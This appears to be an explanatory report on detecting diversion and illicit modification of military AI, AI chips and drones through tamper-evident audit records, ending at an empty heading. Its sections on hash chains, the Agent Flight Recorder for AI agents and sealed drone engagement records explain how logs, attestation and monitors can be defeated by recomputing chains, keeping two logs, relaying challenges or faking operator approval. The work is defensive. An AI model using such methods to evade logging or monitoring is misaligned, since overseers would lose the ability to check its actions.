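# Detecting diversion and illicit modification of military AI and dual-use systems through audit records

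## What diversion and illicit modification are, and what records can show

Governments that export weapons or advanced technology with military uses commonly restrict who may hold the goods and for what purpose. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item, or of access to it, to an unauthorised user, place or purpose. Illicit modification is a change to a system's hardware, software or model that its supplier, owner or licence did not permit. Both are old problems in the arms trade, and they now also affect dual-use systems, which are products with civilian and military uses, such as AI chips, commercial drones and satellite terminals. The supplier is rarely present when either happens, so detecting them depends largely on audit records, which are stored entries about an item's custody, configuration, use or connection that someone can check later.

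### Diversion and its three routes

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the main international agreement on exports of conventional weapons, obliges its members to prevent diversion but does not define the term. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, draws on existing law to describe diversion as the rerouting or appropriation of arms, contrary to national or international law, that leads to a potential change in effective control or ownership. *Preventing Diversion* (Marsh, 2019) describes it more briefly and broadly as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, from the Brussels research group GRIP, extends the term to dual-use goods and to use under prohibited conditions.

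The definition of diversion matters when a buyer keeps the goods but misuses them. If an army buys drones for border patrol and flies them against protesters, their owner and controller stay the same. Marsh and GRIP would still call that diversion. The institute's description is less clear, because it refers to a change in control but also lists unlawful end use as a form of diversion. The wider definition, which includes misuse by the original buyer, fits AI better because a chip's owner can use it for a forbidden purpose without moving it. It also makes detection harder, since a count of the chips would show none missing.

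In diversion during shipment, goods leave the exporter with approval but never reach the approved buyer. Malaret Baldo and colleagues recount the case of the ship *Otterloo*. Two arms dealers posed as brokers for Panama's national police and obtained 3,000 rifles and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition from Nicaragua. They used a fake purchase order and a fake end-user certificate, which names the person or organisation approved to hold and use an exported item (the end user). Nicaraguan officials never checked with the Panamanian police. The captain's bills of lading, the carrier's papers for the cargo, gave Panama as the destination, but the ship went straight to Turbo, in Colombia, and unloaded for a paramilitary group.

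After delivery, goods can be diverted through resale, theft or capture. In Niger in 2013, a senior security officer stole newly acquired Chinese rifles, chiselled off their serial numbers and sold the rifles to members of the armed group Boko Haram. The group took most of what it got from state stockpiles by attacking security positions, and got less from corrupt officers. The risk of diversion does not fall steadily after a shipment arrives. A United Nations (2020) paper on ammunition points out that re-exported goods return to the transfer stage, with all the risks of a new shipment.

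In the third route, an unapproved user gains access to the item over a network while the item itself stays where it should be. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), a news agency report, describes a bill by two members of the US Congress who argue that export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips but let foreign customers rent the same chips from cloud companies. If they are right, much of this renting breaks no export rule, and it counts as diversion only where a licence or the provider's own terms forbid it. Their bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. An attacker can also turn access into something close to possession through model extraction, which Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker describe in *Mind the Gap* (2024). With only an ordinary user's access, the attacker trains a new model on the outputs of an existing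 one until the new model reproduces the original's behaviour.

Nobody can tell from this literature how common each route is. The institute's framework is based on more than 200 cases drawn from public documents, mostly in English, and those cases do not include diversion that went unnoticed.

### Illicit modification

The simplest form of illicit modification is a change to software or firmware, the low-level program that starts and controls a device. Someone might remove the limit on where a drone can fly, or turn off a program's logging.

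A change to model weights is harder to see. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. A large model has billions of them, stored in ordinary files, and further training can change them to add a skill or remove a restriction. A thief can also make an exact copy of the files and leave the originals untouched, so an inventory shows no loss.

Hardware and labels can change too. A workshop can swap a circuit board or move a serial plate from one machine to another. The officer in Niger modified his rifles in this sense to hide a diversion, which is probably the most common reason for tampering with a label.

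Whether a modification is illicit depends on whether it was permitted, which the altered system may not show. Khlaaf and colleagues report that commercial AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune their models (train them further) on military data. An outsider who fine-tuned a copy of the same model in breach of its licence could make an identical technical change. An investigator who proves that the weights changed must still find out who was entitled to change them.

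### Four kinds of record

| Kind of record | What it holds | Who usually keeps it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Serial numbers, shipping papers, end-user certificates, inventories | Exporter, carrier and buyer; for some weapons, the supplier state | Export-control and customs officials |
| Configuration | Software versions, hashes, repairs and replaced parts | Manufacturer and operator | The owner; a supplier state if the contract allows it |
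| Use | Weapon engagements, prompts sent to a model, computing jobs | The armed force or company that runs the system | Internal auditors; outsiders by agreement or legal order |
| Connection | Accounts, network addresses, locations, times | The satellite, cloud or AI service provider | The provider; investigators with legal authority |

Legal requirements cover custody records better than other kinds of records. For US government-to-government arms sales, the procedure is in *End Use Monitoring*, a manual chapter from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme. For the most sensitive items, the military departments report serial numbers before shipment and DSCA enters them in a central database. US personnel posted to the buyer's country then check the serial number on each item against the database. Buyers must agree to let US representatives observe how they use what they bought.

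The same procedure covers use in one respect, because buyers must also give notice when they fire certain missiles. A fired missile can no longer be counted, so unless a radar track, a video or some debris survives, the only evidence for the entry is the buyer's own report.

Configuration, use and connection records exist mostly because companies and armed forces need them for repairs, billing and security. As a result, the operator who would have to explain a forbidden computing job often also keeps the log of computing jobs. Connection records are usually held by the service provider instead, but the provider sees only an account and an address and has to infer who was using them.

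### Comparing a record with something independent

Detecting diversion requires comparing a record with something the forger did not control. The papers aboard the *Otterloo* were prepared for the same fraud and were consistent with one another, so a clerk who compared the certificate with the bill of lading would have found nothing wrong. The comparison may be with another record, such as the Panamanian police's own list of purchases, or with the object itself. For example, the ammunition that Niger's army seized from Boko Haram included Chinese cartridges that the manufacturer's side had originally sold to the Nigerien authorities, which pointed to a leak from the state's own stocks. The comparison may also be with the system's behaviour, such as the way a model answers test questions.

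Digital systems allow comparisons that rifles do not, and these rest on a few basic tools.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. An inspector who has the hash of the approved weights can therefore check whether a file is identical to the approved one. A mismatch does not show how much the model has changed, because storing the weights in a different number format also changes the hash, even when the model behaves almost exactly as before.

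A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to exactly that data. The check is reliable only while the algorithm is sound and the private key stays private. A time stamp links data to a time. A time stamp from a device's own clock is weak evidence, because the device's operator may be able to reset the clock. A stronger time stamp comes from an outside service that signs the data's hash together with the time, which shows that the data existed by then but not that it was true.

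Remote attestation combines these tools to produce a signed statement from a device's hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded. As the device starts, it hashes each program before running it and stores the hashes in a protected security chip. On request, the chip signs the hashes with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key, recorded with the device's serial number.

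Suppose an export register lists 100 AI servers at an approved data centre. Auditors visit and count 100 servers, and the number on every label matches the register. They then send each server a new random number. Its security chip should return hashes of the loaded software, with a signature that covers both the hashes and the random number. Because the random number is new each time, a reply saved from an earlier check will fail. Ninety-three servers return valid signatures and approved software hashes, and seven return nothing.

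The count missed the problem because it compared labels with a list, and labels are easy to forge. AI servers that later figured in criminal cases had passed audits. But the seven missing replies do not prove diversion. The machines may be switched off or disconnected from the network, or a technician may have replaced a circuit board without updating the register. They may also be empty cases with copied labels, while the real servers run in another country. To find out, the auditors can open the cases, look for the seven serial numbers in the manufacturer's repair log, or check whether any of the seven keys has recently contacted the manufacturer's update service from somewhere else.

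The 93 good replies are also weaker evidence than they seem. A valid signature shows that the right chip is running somewhere, but a dishonest operator could forward the auditors' number over the internet to a server abroad and pass back its reply. Auditors can make that harder by disconnecting the machines from the network and sending the number by cable. Even then, the reply shows what software the server loaded but doesn't show whose work it was doing. All 100 machines could pass while an unapproved customer rented every one of them, and only use or connection records could provide evidence of that.

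Sampling would have made matters worse. If the auditors had challenged ten servers picked at random, they would have had about a 47 per cent chance of missing all seven.

### The legal duties to monitor and keep records

Section 40A of the US Arms Export Control Act, *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*, requires the President to set up a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", so far as practicable, that recipients comply with the conditions on use, transfer and security. The programme must verify the end use of items that contain sensitive technology, that are especially easy to divert, or whose misuse could have serious consequences. It must also prevent diversion of the technology inside them, for instance through reverse engineering. The section still applies when defence articles pass to a third country. It does not cover commercial AI chips,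 which fall under the separate export rules for dual-use goods.

Export recordkeeping rules mainly cover documents. *Recordkeeping*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters and their agents to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and export documents for five years. The five-year period restarts at any re-export or diversion they know of. Officials may inspect and copy the records, and can issue subpoenas within the United States if a company refuses. *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the owners and operators of ships and aircraft that carry exports to keep records for five years.

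The export recordkeeping rules leave a gap for anyone tracing a diverted server, because they list serial numbers as a required record only for certain firearms. A chip exporter who writes down serial numbers must keep them as part of the transaction's records, but the list does not expressly require writing them down. The rules also exempt most warranty certificates, which might show where a machine ended up. A special provision on Libya shows that regulators can ask for more. It requires some licence holders to record where in the country they intend to use the goods, who else may have temporary access, and when the goods wear out or leave the country.

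Congress may close part of the gap for chips with a bill that was still under negotiation in November 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Periodic on-site inventories would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound and applies to any inventory announced in advance.

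Article 11 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (ATT) requires states involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion, and to act when they detect it, for example by alerting other affected states. Article 8 requires importing states to supply information on request, which may include end-user documents. Article 12 requires each party to keep national records of its export authorisations or its actual exports for at least ten years. It encourages parties to include quantities, models and end users, but does not mention serial numbers. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, so it leaves out AI chips and AI models. The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States signed the treaty but gave notice in 2019 that it does not intend to join.

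The US rules against falsifying records are strict for their age. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration*, which governs arms manufacturers and exporters, forbids altering a stored record unless the system also stores what changed, who changed it and when. BIS sets much the same condition for companies that keep reproductions instead of original documents. Neither rule specifies how to log changes, and in both cases the company that might want to alter a record also runs the system that is supposed to log the alteration.

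## How records are made to reveal later alteration

Cryptography can make a record-keeper's own log tamper-evident, so that others can detect later alterations, though it does not prevent them. The methods are decades old and need little computing power, but they all require someone outside the record-keeper's control to hold a small piece of data.

### A hash chain

Suppose an army buys a drone on condition that it keeps the module that limits where the drone can fly. The army's workshop keeps a maintenance log. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the logging program hashes the whole entry, including that earlier hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

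| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: drone received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 March: flight-limit module removed | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 2 April: left motor replaced | b40a | 19f3 |
| 4 | 20 April: battery replaced | 19f3 | e86d |

An inspection is due in May, so the workshop's manager changes "removed" to "inspected" in entry 2. An auditor who rehashes that entry gets 52d7 instead of b40a. The manager can overwrite the hash stored beside entry 2, but entry 3 still contains b40a, so the link between the two entries fails. The other links still hold, so the auditor can trace the fault to entry 2.

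A more careful manager would also update the later entries. She would copy 52d7 into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash to a617, and then copy a617 into entry 4, whose hash becomes 03bc. The log is then consistent again, and a computer can make these changes in a fraction of a second. An auditor who has only the log can't tell that it was altered.

The forgery fails if someone else already holds e86d. If the workshop had to send its latest hash to the supplier state at the end of each month, the supplier would have received e86d in April and would now find a log that ends in 03bc. To avoid detection, the manager would need a false log that still produced e86d, and nobody has published a practical way to do that with full SHA-256 hashes. The supplier doesn't need to see the log until it checks it, which may matter to an army that treats its maintenance records as secret.

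A lodged hash can reveal only later changes to entries already in the log. If the manager had falsified entry 2 on 10 March, the supplier would have received the hash of a log that was already false. A single lodged hash also doesn't show which entry changed or what it originally contained. If the workshop had lodged a hash after every entry, the supplier could find the first altered one, but would still need a copy of the original text to recover it.

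Other machines, as well as the supplier state, can serve as the outsider. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes how machines can record one another's latest hashes, so that a forger has to alter the logs on several machines at once.

Hash functions also become less secure over time, which matters for records that states must keep for ten years. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay by the programmer Russ Cox, notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995. In 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest record-keeper could use such a weakness to prepare two versions of an entry, lodge the hash they share and swap the versions later. The usual precaution is to hash old records again with a newer function, and lodge the new hashes, before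 the old function is broken.

### Forward integrity

A drone or a remote server may go for days without contacting anyone who could hold its latest hash. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in a 1997 technical report on what they called forward integrity. The machine authenticates its entries with a secret key, replaces the key at intervals and erases the old one. Someone who breaks in finds only the current key and can't use it to forge entries from earlier periods.

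In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the key changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. For entry number j, the logging machine does three things:

1. It computes the hash chain's latest value, Yⱼ, from the new entry and the previous value.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a message authentication code for Yⱼ. This code works like a signature, except that the person who checks it needs the same secret key.
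3. It hashes Aⱼ to get the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, and erases Aⱼ.

A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds key A₅₀₁ and can compute every later key from it, but can't work back to A₅₀₀. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute all the keys and check all the codes.

The intruder can still delete old entries, though not replace them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that can't overwrite data, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can guarantee only that the trusted machine will detect the deletion if the two machines eventually communicate.

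Many systems change the key at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes. This is simpler, but an intruder can forge any record from the interval in which the break-in happens. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, also found serious flaws in the implementation of sealing in journald, a logging program in many Linux distributions, although the theory behind it was sound. The technique remains in use. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* records a decision to adopt it for a platform that runs several virtual machines on one computer, with separate protection for each machine's log.

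Forward integrity assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start and erased its keys. That is reasonable if the danger is a thief who breaks into a server to copy model weights, or an enemy who captures a drone, but not if the buyer is the suspect, because a buyer who administers the server from the first day can copy A₀ before logging begins and forge everything afterwards. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach therefore treat whoever runs the log as untrustworthy throughout, and their design relies instead on frequent checks by outsiders.

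### Hash trees

Frequent checks of a plain hash chain are slow because the auditor has to follow every link between the entry in question and the lodged hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a tree and needed three kilobytes.

To build a hash tree, a program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For the four-entry maintenance log, with H for the hash function and h₁ to h₄ for the hashes of the entries, the steps are:

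- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If the supplier holds the root and asks about entry 2, the army sends the text of that entry with h₁ and h₃₄. The supplier hashes the text to get h₂, then combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂. It combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with the root. This proof uses two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since a million is just under 2²⁰, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

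The supplier learns nothing about the other three entries except their hashes. If those entries are short and predictable, such as a date with a serial number, the program should add a random number to each before hashing it. Otherwise the supplier could hash likely entries until one matched.

A tree also allows a short proof that today's log begins with everything an auditor saw last month. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives an example in which six hashes show that a log of 13 entries starts with the same seven entries as an earlier one. Google's Chrome browser has used logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites, so the method has had heavy use in practice.

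A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the supplier state and another for its own auditors. Each log would pass every check when examined alone. The two recipients would detect the fraud only if they compared roots, or if the operator had to publish each root where everyone sees the same one. The operator would have to maintain both versions indefinitely, because each recipient would expect every later log to extend the one it had already seen.

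These methods reveal alteration only if someone checks the records. Crosby and Wallach note that if the operator knows nobody will audit an entry, it can alter that entry without being detected. Their design needs at least one incorruptible auditor, and some auditor has to check every root the operator issues.

### Missing entries

Sequence numbers expose a deletion from the middle of a log. If the maintenance log jumps from entry 2 to entry 4, entry 3 is missing. The manager can't renumber the remaining entries unnoticed, because the program includes the numbers in what it hashes. Sequence numbers don't reveal entries cut from the end, because a log that runs from 1 to 90 looks complete even if ten more entries once followed.

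Regular "still running" entries help reveal when the end of a log is missing. If a machine should make an entry every hour and its log stops at 14:00, an auditor who looks at 16:00 knows that something is missing. CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, works this way. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service issues a signed digest every hour, containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. It issues one even when there has been no activity, so a customer can show that an hour was empty.

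When a customer stops logging, CloudTrail issues a final digest, which can cover the stop command. The first digest after a restart does not link to the earlier ones. In an example from AWS, a customer turns digests off at noon on 2 January and back on at noon on 10 January, which leaves eight days of log files with no digests to check them against. If the customer had stopped logging altogether, an auditor would know how long the gap lasted but nothing about what happened during it.

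Gaps in the records can have innocent causes. AWS mentions faulty storage permissions and service disruptions, after which digests may arrive late and out of order. A drone would also stop reporting behind a mountain or under radio jamming. The supplier and the buyer therefore need to agree in advance how long a gap justifies an inspection. A single gap is weak evidence, but a server that stops reporting every weekend is worth inspecting.

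### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in a recorder for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands, calling other software and delegating to other agents. The recorder makes one record per action, with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the safety rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent that requested the work. The designers left out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

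The recorder links these records in a hash chain and builds a hash tree for every batch of 100. It then hashes each tree's root, Mₜ, together with the result for the previous batch, Rₜ₋₁:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

It posts only the 32-byte Rₜ to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The encrypted contents of the records stay off the blockchain, and the operator can release the key to one record without exposing the rest.

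The researchers tested the design by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the recorder detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and public posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
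| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions only in the last of the ten entries, because no later entry held its hash.

The 100 per cent figures for the chain and tree apply only to a forger who alters an entry and leaves the other hashes alone. Someone who controlled the whole log could, like the careful manager, recompute the chain and the tree, and only a root stored elsewhere would expose the change. The test confirms that the program works as designed, but the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and nobody tried to defeat the recorder.

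The full system adds little overhead. It took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, against about 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage against 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the program had to close a batch and sign the posting. Posting 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These dollar figures are projections from 100 postings to a test network and assumed fees. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer events open to alteration. With batches of 100 and one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records.

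The separate fields may help an auditor as much as the cryptography does. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the right field returned only the relevant match.

Most arms exports probably don't need a blockchain. It is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes, but a supplier state and a buyer sign an agreement before delivery and could name an auditor in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a time-stamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have agreed on an auditor, though they didn't test those alternatives.

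### Shared ledgers for export documents

Export documents are a harder case because they pass through more hands. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, considers a shared ledger for the end-user certificates of dual-use goods. The paper covers biological equipment and materials, but the same kind of ledger could hold certificates for AI chips.

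Under this scheme, the exporter, the recipient and the authorities of the exporting, transit and receiving states would connect to one ledger. National licensing authorities would decide who could read or write which parts, so that customs officers in a transit state could check a certificate without seeing commercial secrets. The ledger would hash and time-stamp every change, so anyone who altered the destination mid-shipment would leave a trace visible to the other members.

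Smith and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still submit a false document or use a false identity at the outset, but they expect digital identity checks to make detection much more likely. The *Otterloo* case partly supports them. A ledger alone would have preserved the fake Panamanian purchase order without exposing it. If the ledger had also required the Panamanian police to approve the certificate through their own verified account, the fraud would probably have failed, unless the dealers had bribed someone with access to that account, although a telephone call from Nicaragua to the police would have had the same effect.

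Adoption may be a bigger obstacle than cryptography. Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they were closing TradeLens, their shared ledger for shipping, because too few companies had joined. In weapons control, Smith and colleagues point to a prototype for resolving discrepancies in chemical trade records and another for information on nuclear safeguards. An export ledger would need a provider that every member trusted and would have to accept many national document formats. It would also have to include transit states, since a smuggler could otherwise route goods through a country that hadn't joined.

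### False entries, unrecorded events and disabled recorders

None of these methods checks whether an entry was true when someone made it. If the workshop's technician removes the flight-limit module and writes "module inspected", the hash chain will preserve the false entry. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious user can likewise insert garbage in their own design.

A technician who makes a false entry in a tamper-evident log can't change it later without detection. Suppose a company records on 9 March that a server is in its approved data centre, and lodges the log's hash. In June the manufacturer finds that the same server contacted its update service from another country on 10 March. In an ordinary log, the company could add a backdated entry for a repair trip abroad. The lodged hash would expose that change, so the contradiction stays in the record. This is probably the most useful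 thing a tamper-evident log can do against diversion, but it works only if the investigator has a second source.

If an event never reaches the recorder, nothing in the log shows that it is missing. Sequence numbers don't help, because the recorder numbers only what it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their goals, so their recorder misses anything an agent does through another route. They suggest using remote attestation to prove that the program through which an agent acts is the approved version. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't cover physical tampering by a technician. Any sealed record of weapon engagements, such as the one proposed for armed uncrewed vehicles, has the same weakness if the weapon can fire without the recorder.

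Switching the recorder off is easier to notice than writing false entries, provided that someone expects regular entries and follows up when they stop. A capable intruder would therefore leave it on. Schneier and Kelsey observe that an intruder who controls a machine can make it record anything, including hourly entries reporting that all is well.

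## A proposal to seal the records of armed uncrewed vehicles

A drone that a person controls from the ground and a drone that chooses its own targets can be the same aircraft with different software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check after an attack whether a person had ordered it. The scheme seals a record of each attack with hashes and time stamps, and the armed force that made the record keeps it.

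### Why inspecting the software is not enough

Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that supports a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because most have no room for a crew and inspectors can see gun mounts and bomb bays. But when Altmann wrote *Verification Is Possible* (2024), about 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft, and he did not expect them to give the aircraft up soon. The treaty would therefore have to allow remote control and forbid only autonomous attack.

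A remotely operated weapon may be able to find, track and rank targets by itself, and need an operator only for the signal to fire. A single software change could remove that need. The modified weapon would look exactly like the approved one, so a treaty inspector would have difficulty detecting the change, as would an exporter that sold drones on condition that a person approves every shot.

Armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read their weapons' control software. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even clearly written code is hard to interpret and that a state could deliberately obscure it. Even if inspectors read the code and found nothing wrong, the armed forces could load a different version soon after they left. Remote attestation could show which version a weapon had loaded, but only at the time of the check, and inspectors would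 still have to work out what it did.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore gave up on proving that a weapon could not attack autonomously. Their proposed treaty would require an accountable person to select the target and order the attack every time, and an international body would check the records of particular attacks afterwards.

### How the scheme works

The control console makes the main record, which includes the video and other data the operator saw, the commands the console received, and a camera's view of the operator's hands on the controls. The record also includes codes for the operator and the responsible commander. Each person might carry their code in a physical key, without which the weapon would not work.

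The record of the engagement is a segment of this data that starts just before the operator selects the target and includes the order to fire. A device at the console, the "glass box", stores the record's hash and the time of the order, which Gubrud and Altmann together call a "use of force identifier". They call the device a glass box rather than a black box because its hardware and software would be public, which should let both the army and the inspectors check what it does.

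The weapon carries a second glass box. It detects a missile launch or gunshot on its own, from a signal sent by the weapon, or both, and stores the time with a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier over the communications link to the weapon's box, which stores a copy.

Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically to download the contents of both boxes and check that the boxes work and nobody has moved them. In Altmann's 2024 version, the body could also collect the codes from a national server over a secure channel. The body later asks for the original data on some attacks, which it picks at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the data no longer matters to the fighting. The body then checks this data against the hash it already holds.

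Anyone who broke into the body's database could read the time stamps and learn when attacks took place and how many there were. Gubrud and Altmann argue that an intruder would find only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. An army would probably mind the exposure of its attack times more if the body collected codes every day rather than twice a year.

They also want a state to be able to reveal selected details to an inquiry. The army would need to make a small change to allow this, replacing the single hash with a hash tree over the parts of the record.

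### Two engagements

The times below are invented. The selection time comes from the sealed record, and the glass boxes store the other three.

| Event | First engagement | Second engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects the target | 14:06:10.0 | 02:15:11.0 |
| Operator orders the weapon to fire | 14:06:31.2 | 02:15:11.9 |
| Weapon fires | 14:06:32.0 | 02:15:08.4 |
| Identifier reaches the weapon | 14:06:34.5 | 02:15:14.1 |

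In the first engagement, the weapon fires 0.8 seconds after the order. The console's box stores the hash, say 4f8a, with the time 14:06:31.2, and the weapon's box receives the same pair about three seconds later. Ten months later, the treaty body asks for the record. The file the army hands over also hashes to 4f8a, so nobody has altered it since the attack, and the video shows that the operator watched the target for 21 seconds before giving the order.

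In the second engagement, the records show the weapon firing 3.5 seconds before anyone ordered it to. The onboard computer may have made the decision, and the operator may have pressed the button afterwards to create a record. But a console clock that was four seconds fast would produce the same figures after a proper attack. A dishonest army could also set the console's clock ten seconds slow, so that orders given after the weapon fired appeared to come before. The scheme depends on the two clocks agreeing to within a fraction of a second, and the 2013 paper doesn't explain how to keep them synchronized. Inspectors would at least need to test the clocks on every visit.

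Suppose the weapon's box also shows a shot at 02:40:00 with no identifier. The inspectors would check the downloads from the consoles. If a console issued an identifier at 02:39:59, the link probably failed just after the shot. If none did, nobody at a monitored console ordered the attack, and the army has to explain who or what did.

### How an army might cheat

The scheme covers only weapons that a state has registered with the treaty body, so a state could keep a second fleet without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That is plausible for swarms designed to destroy major weapon systems, but much less so for small drones. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills and that hobbyists have built autonomous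 paintball turrets at home. Altmann proposes that inspectors also use witness statements and internet searches. Investigators might also find wreckage without a glass box, but they would still have to show whose weapon it was.

An army could also seal false data. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and claim only that they can make the evidence hard to forge. The onboard computer might pick a target and send a request to the console, where a program would imitate the operator's click. The order would then precede the shot, as it should. The army would also need to produce convincing video of a person at the controls within seconds, because the weapon's box should receive the identifier almost at once. That was a serious obstacle in 2013, but AI video generators have since reduced it. It would be even simpler to have a soldier press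 the button on cue.

An army that cheated in this way would lose some of what it wanted from autonomy. Altmann thinks the strongest military motive is speed, since a machine can react in a fraction of a second while an operator needs time to receive the video and think. A weapon that waits for a faked order still has the communication delay, and it still can't attack without a link. But it would need fewer skilled operators, which may be enough reason for an army short of people to cheat.

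Jamming creates the opposite problem by making an honest army look guilty. The link may fail just after the operator's order reaches the weapon, so that the identifier never arrives. The console's box would still show that someone gave an order, but not that this weapon received it. If links fail often, missing identifiers will be common, and a few autonomous attacks could go unnoticed among them. The evidence would also be weakest where jamming is heaviest, which is where armies have the most reason to want weapons that can finish an attack alone.

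Many drones explode on the target, destroying any glass box on board. For these, Altmann proposed in 2024 that the weapon immediately send its pre-attack data to the control station, whose glass box would store both hashes. This saves the data but leaves only one box holding the record. In the original scheme, an army had to falsify two boxes in two places, but here all the data passes through one station that the army controls. The weapon must also stay connected to the station until it has sent the data. Altmann lists the rules for self-destructing weapons among the parts of the proposal that still need work.

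An operator who approves every suggestion without looking at it would pass all the checks on hashes and times. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem and criticised the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy for leaving "target selection" so vague that an operator might only have to say "Go". They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. They also suggest that the operator take one deliberate action to select the target and another to fire.

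An inquiry could see from the sealed video whether an operator had approved 300 targets in a row after two seconds each, but the treaty would have to define how much attention is enough. A human decision can also rest on bad data. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Citing a Military Times investigation, they attribute the strike to Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, whose outdated data still classified the school as a military compound. A sealed record of such a strike might contain every approval the rules required, even though the target data was wrong.

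Altmann suggests requesting data when a battlefield reaction seems too fast for a human, or when a swarm splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. For example, suppose a force makes 60 separate attacks in a minute and its records show that an operator spent 20 seconds on each. One person can handle three such attacks a minute, so the force needed 20 operators. If the codes in the records belong to only five people, the records are false.

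Random checks would be less powerful. If 10 of 1,000 attacks were autonomous and the treaty body examined 50 at random, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one autonomous attack, and it would then have to recognise that attack as autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 design a "conceptual sketch". In 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to build the glass boxes and test them in simulations, and he wrote that cheating and the countermeasures to it "need to be studied systematically". He does not expect cost to be an obstacle, because armed forces already record their remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used.

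### Whether such a ban is verifiable

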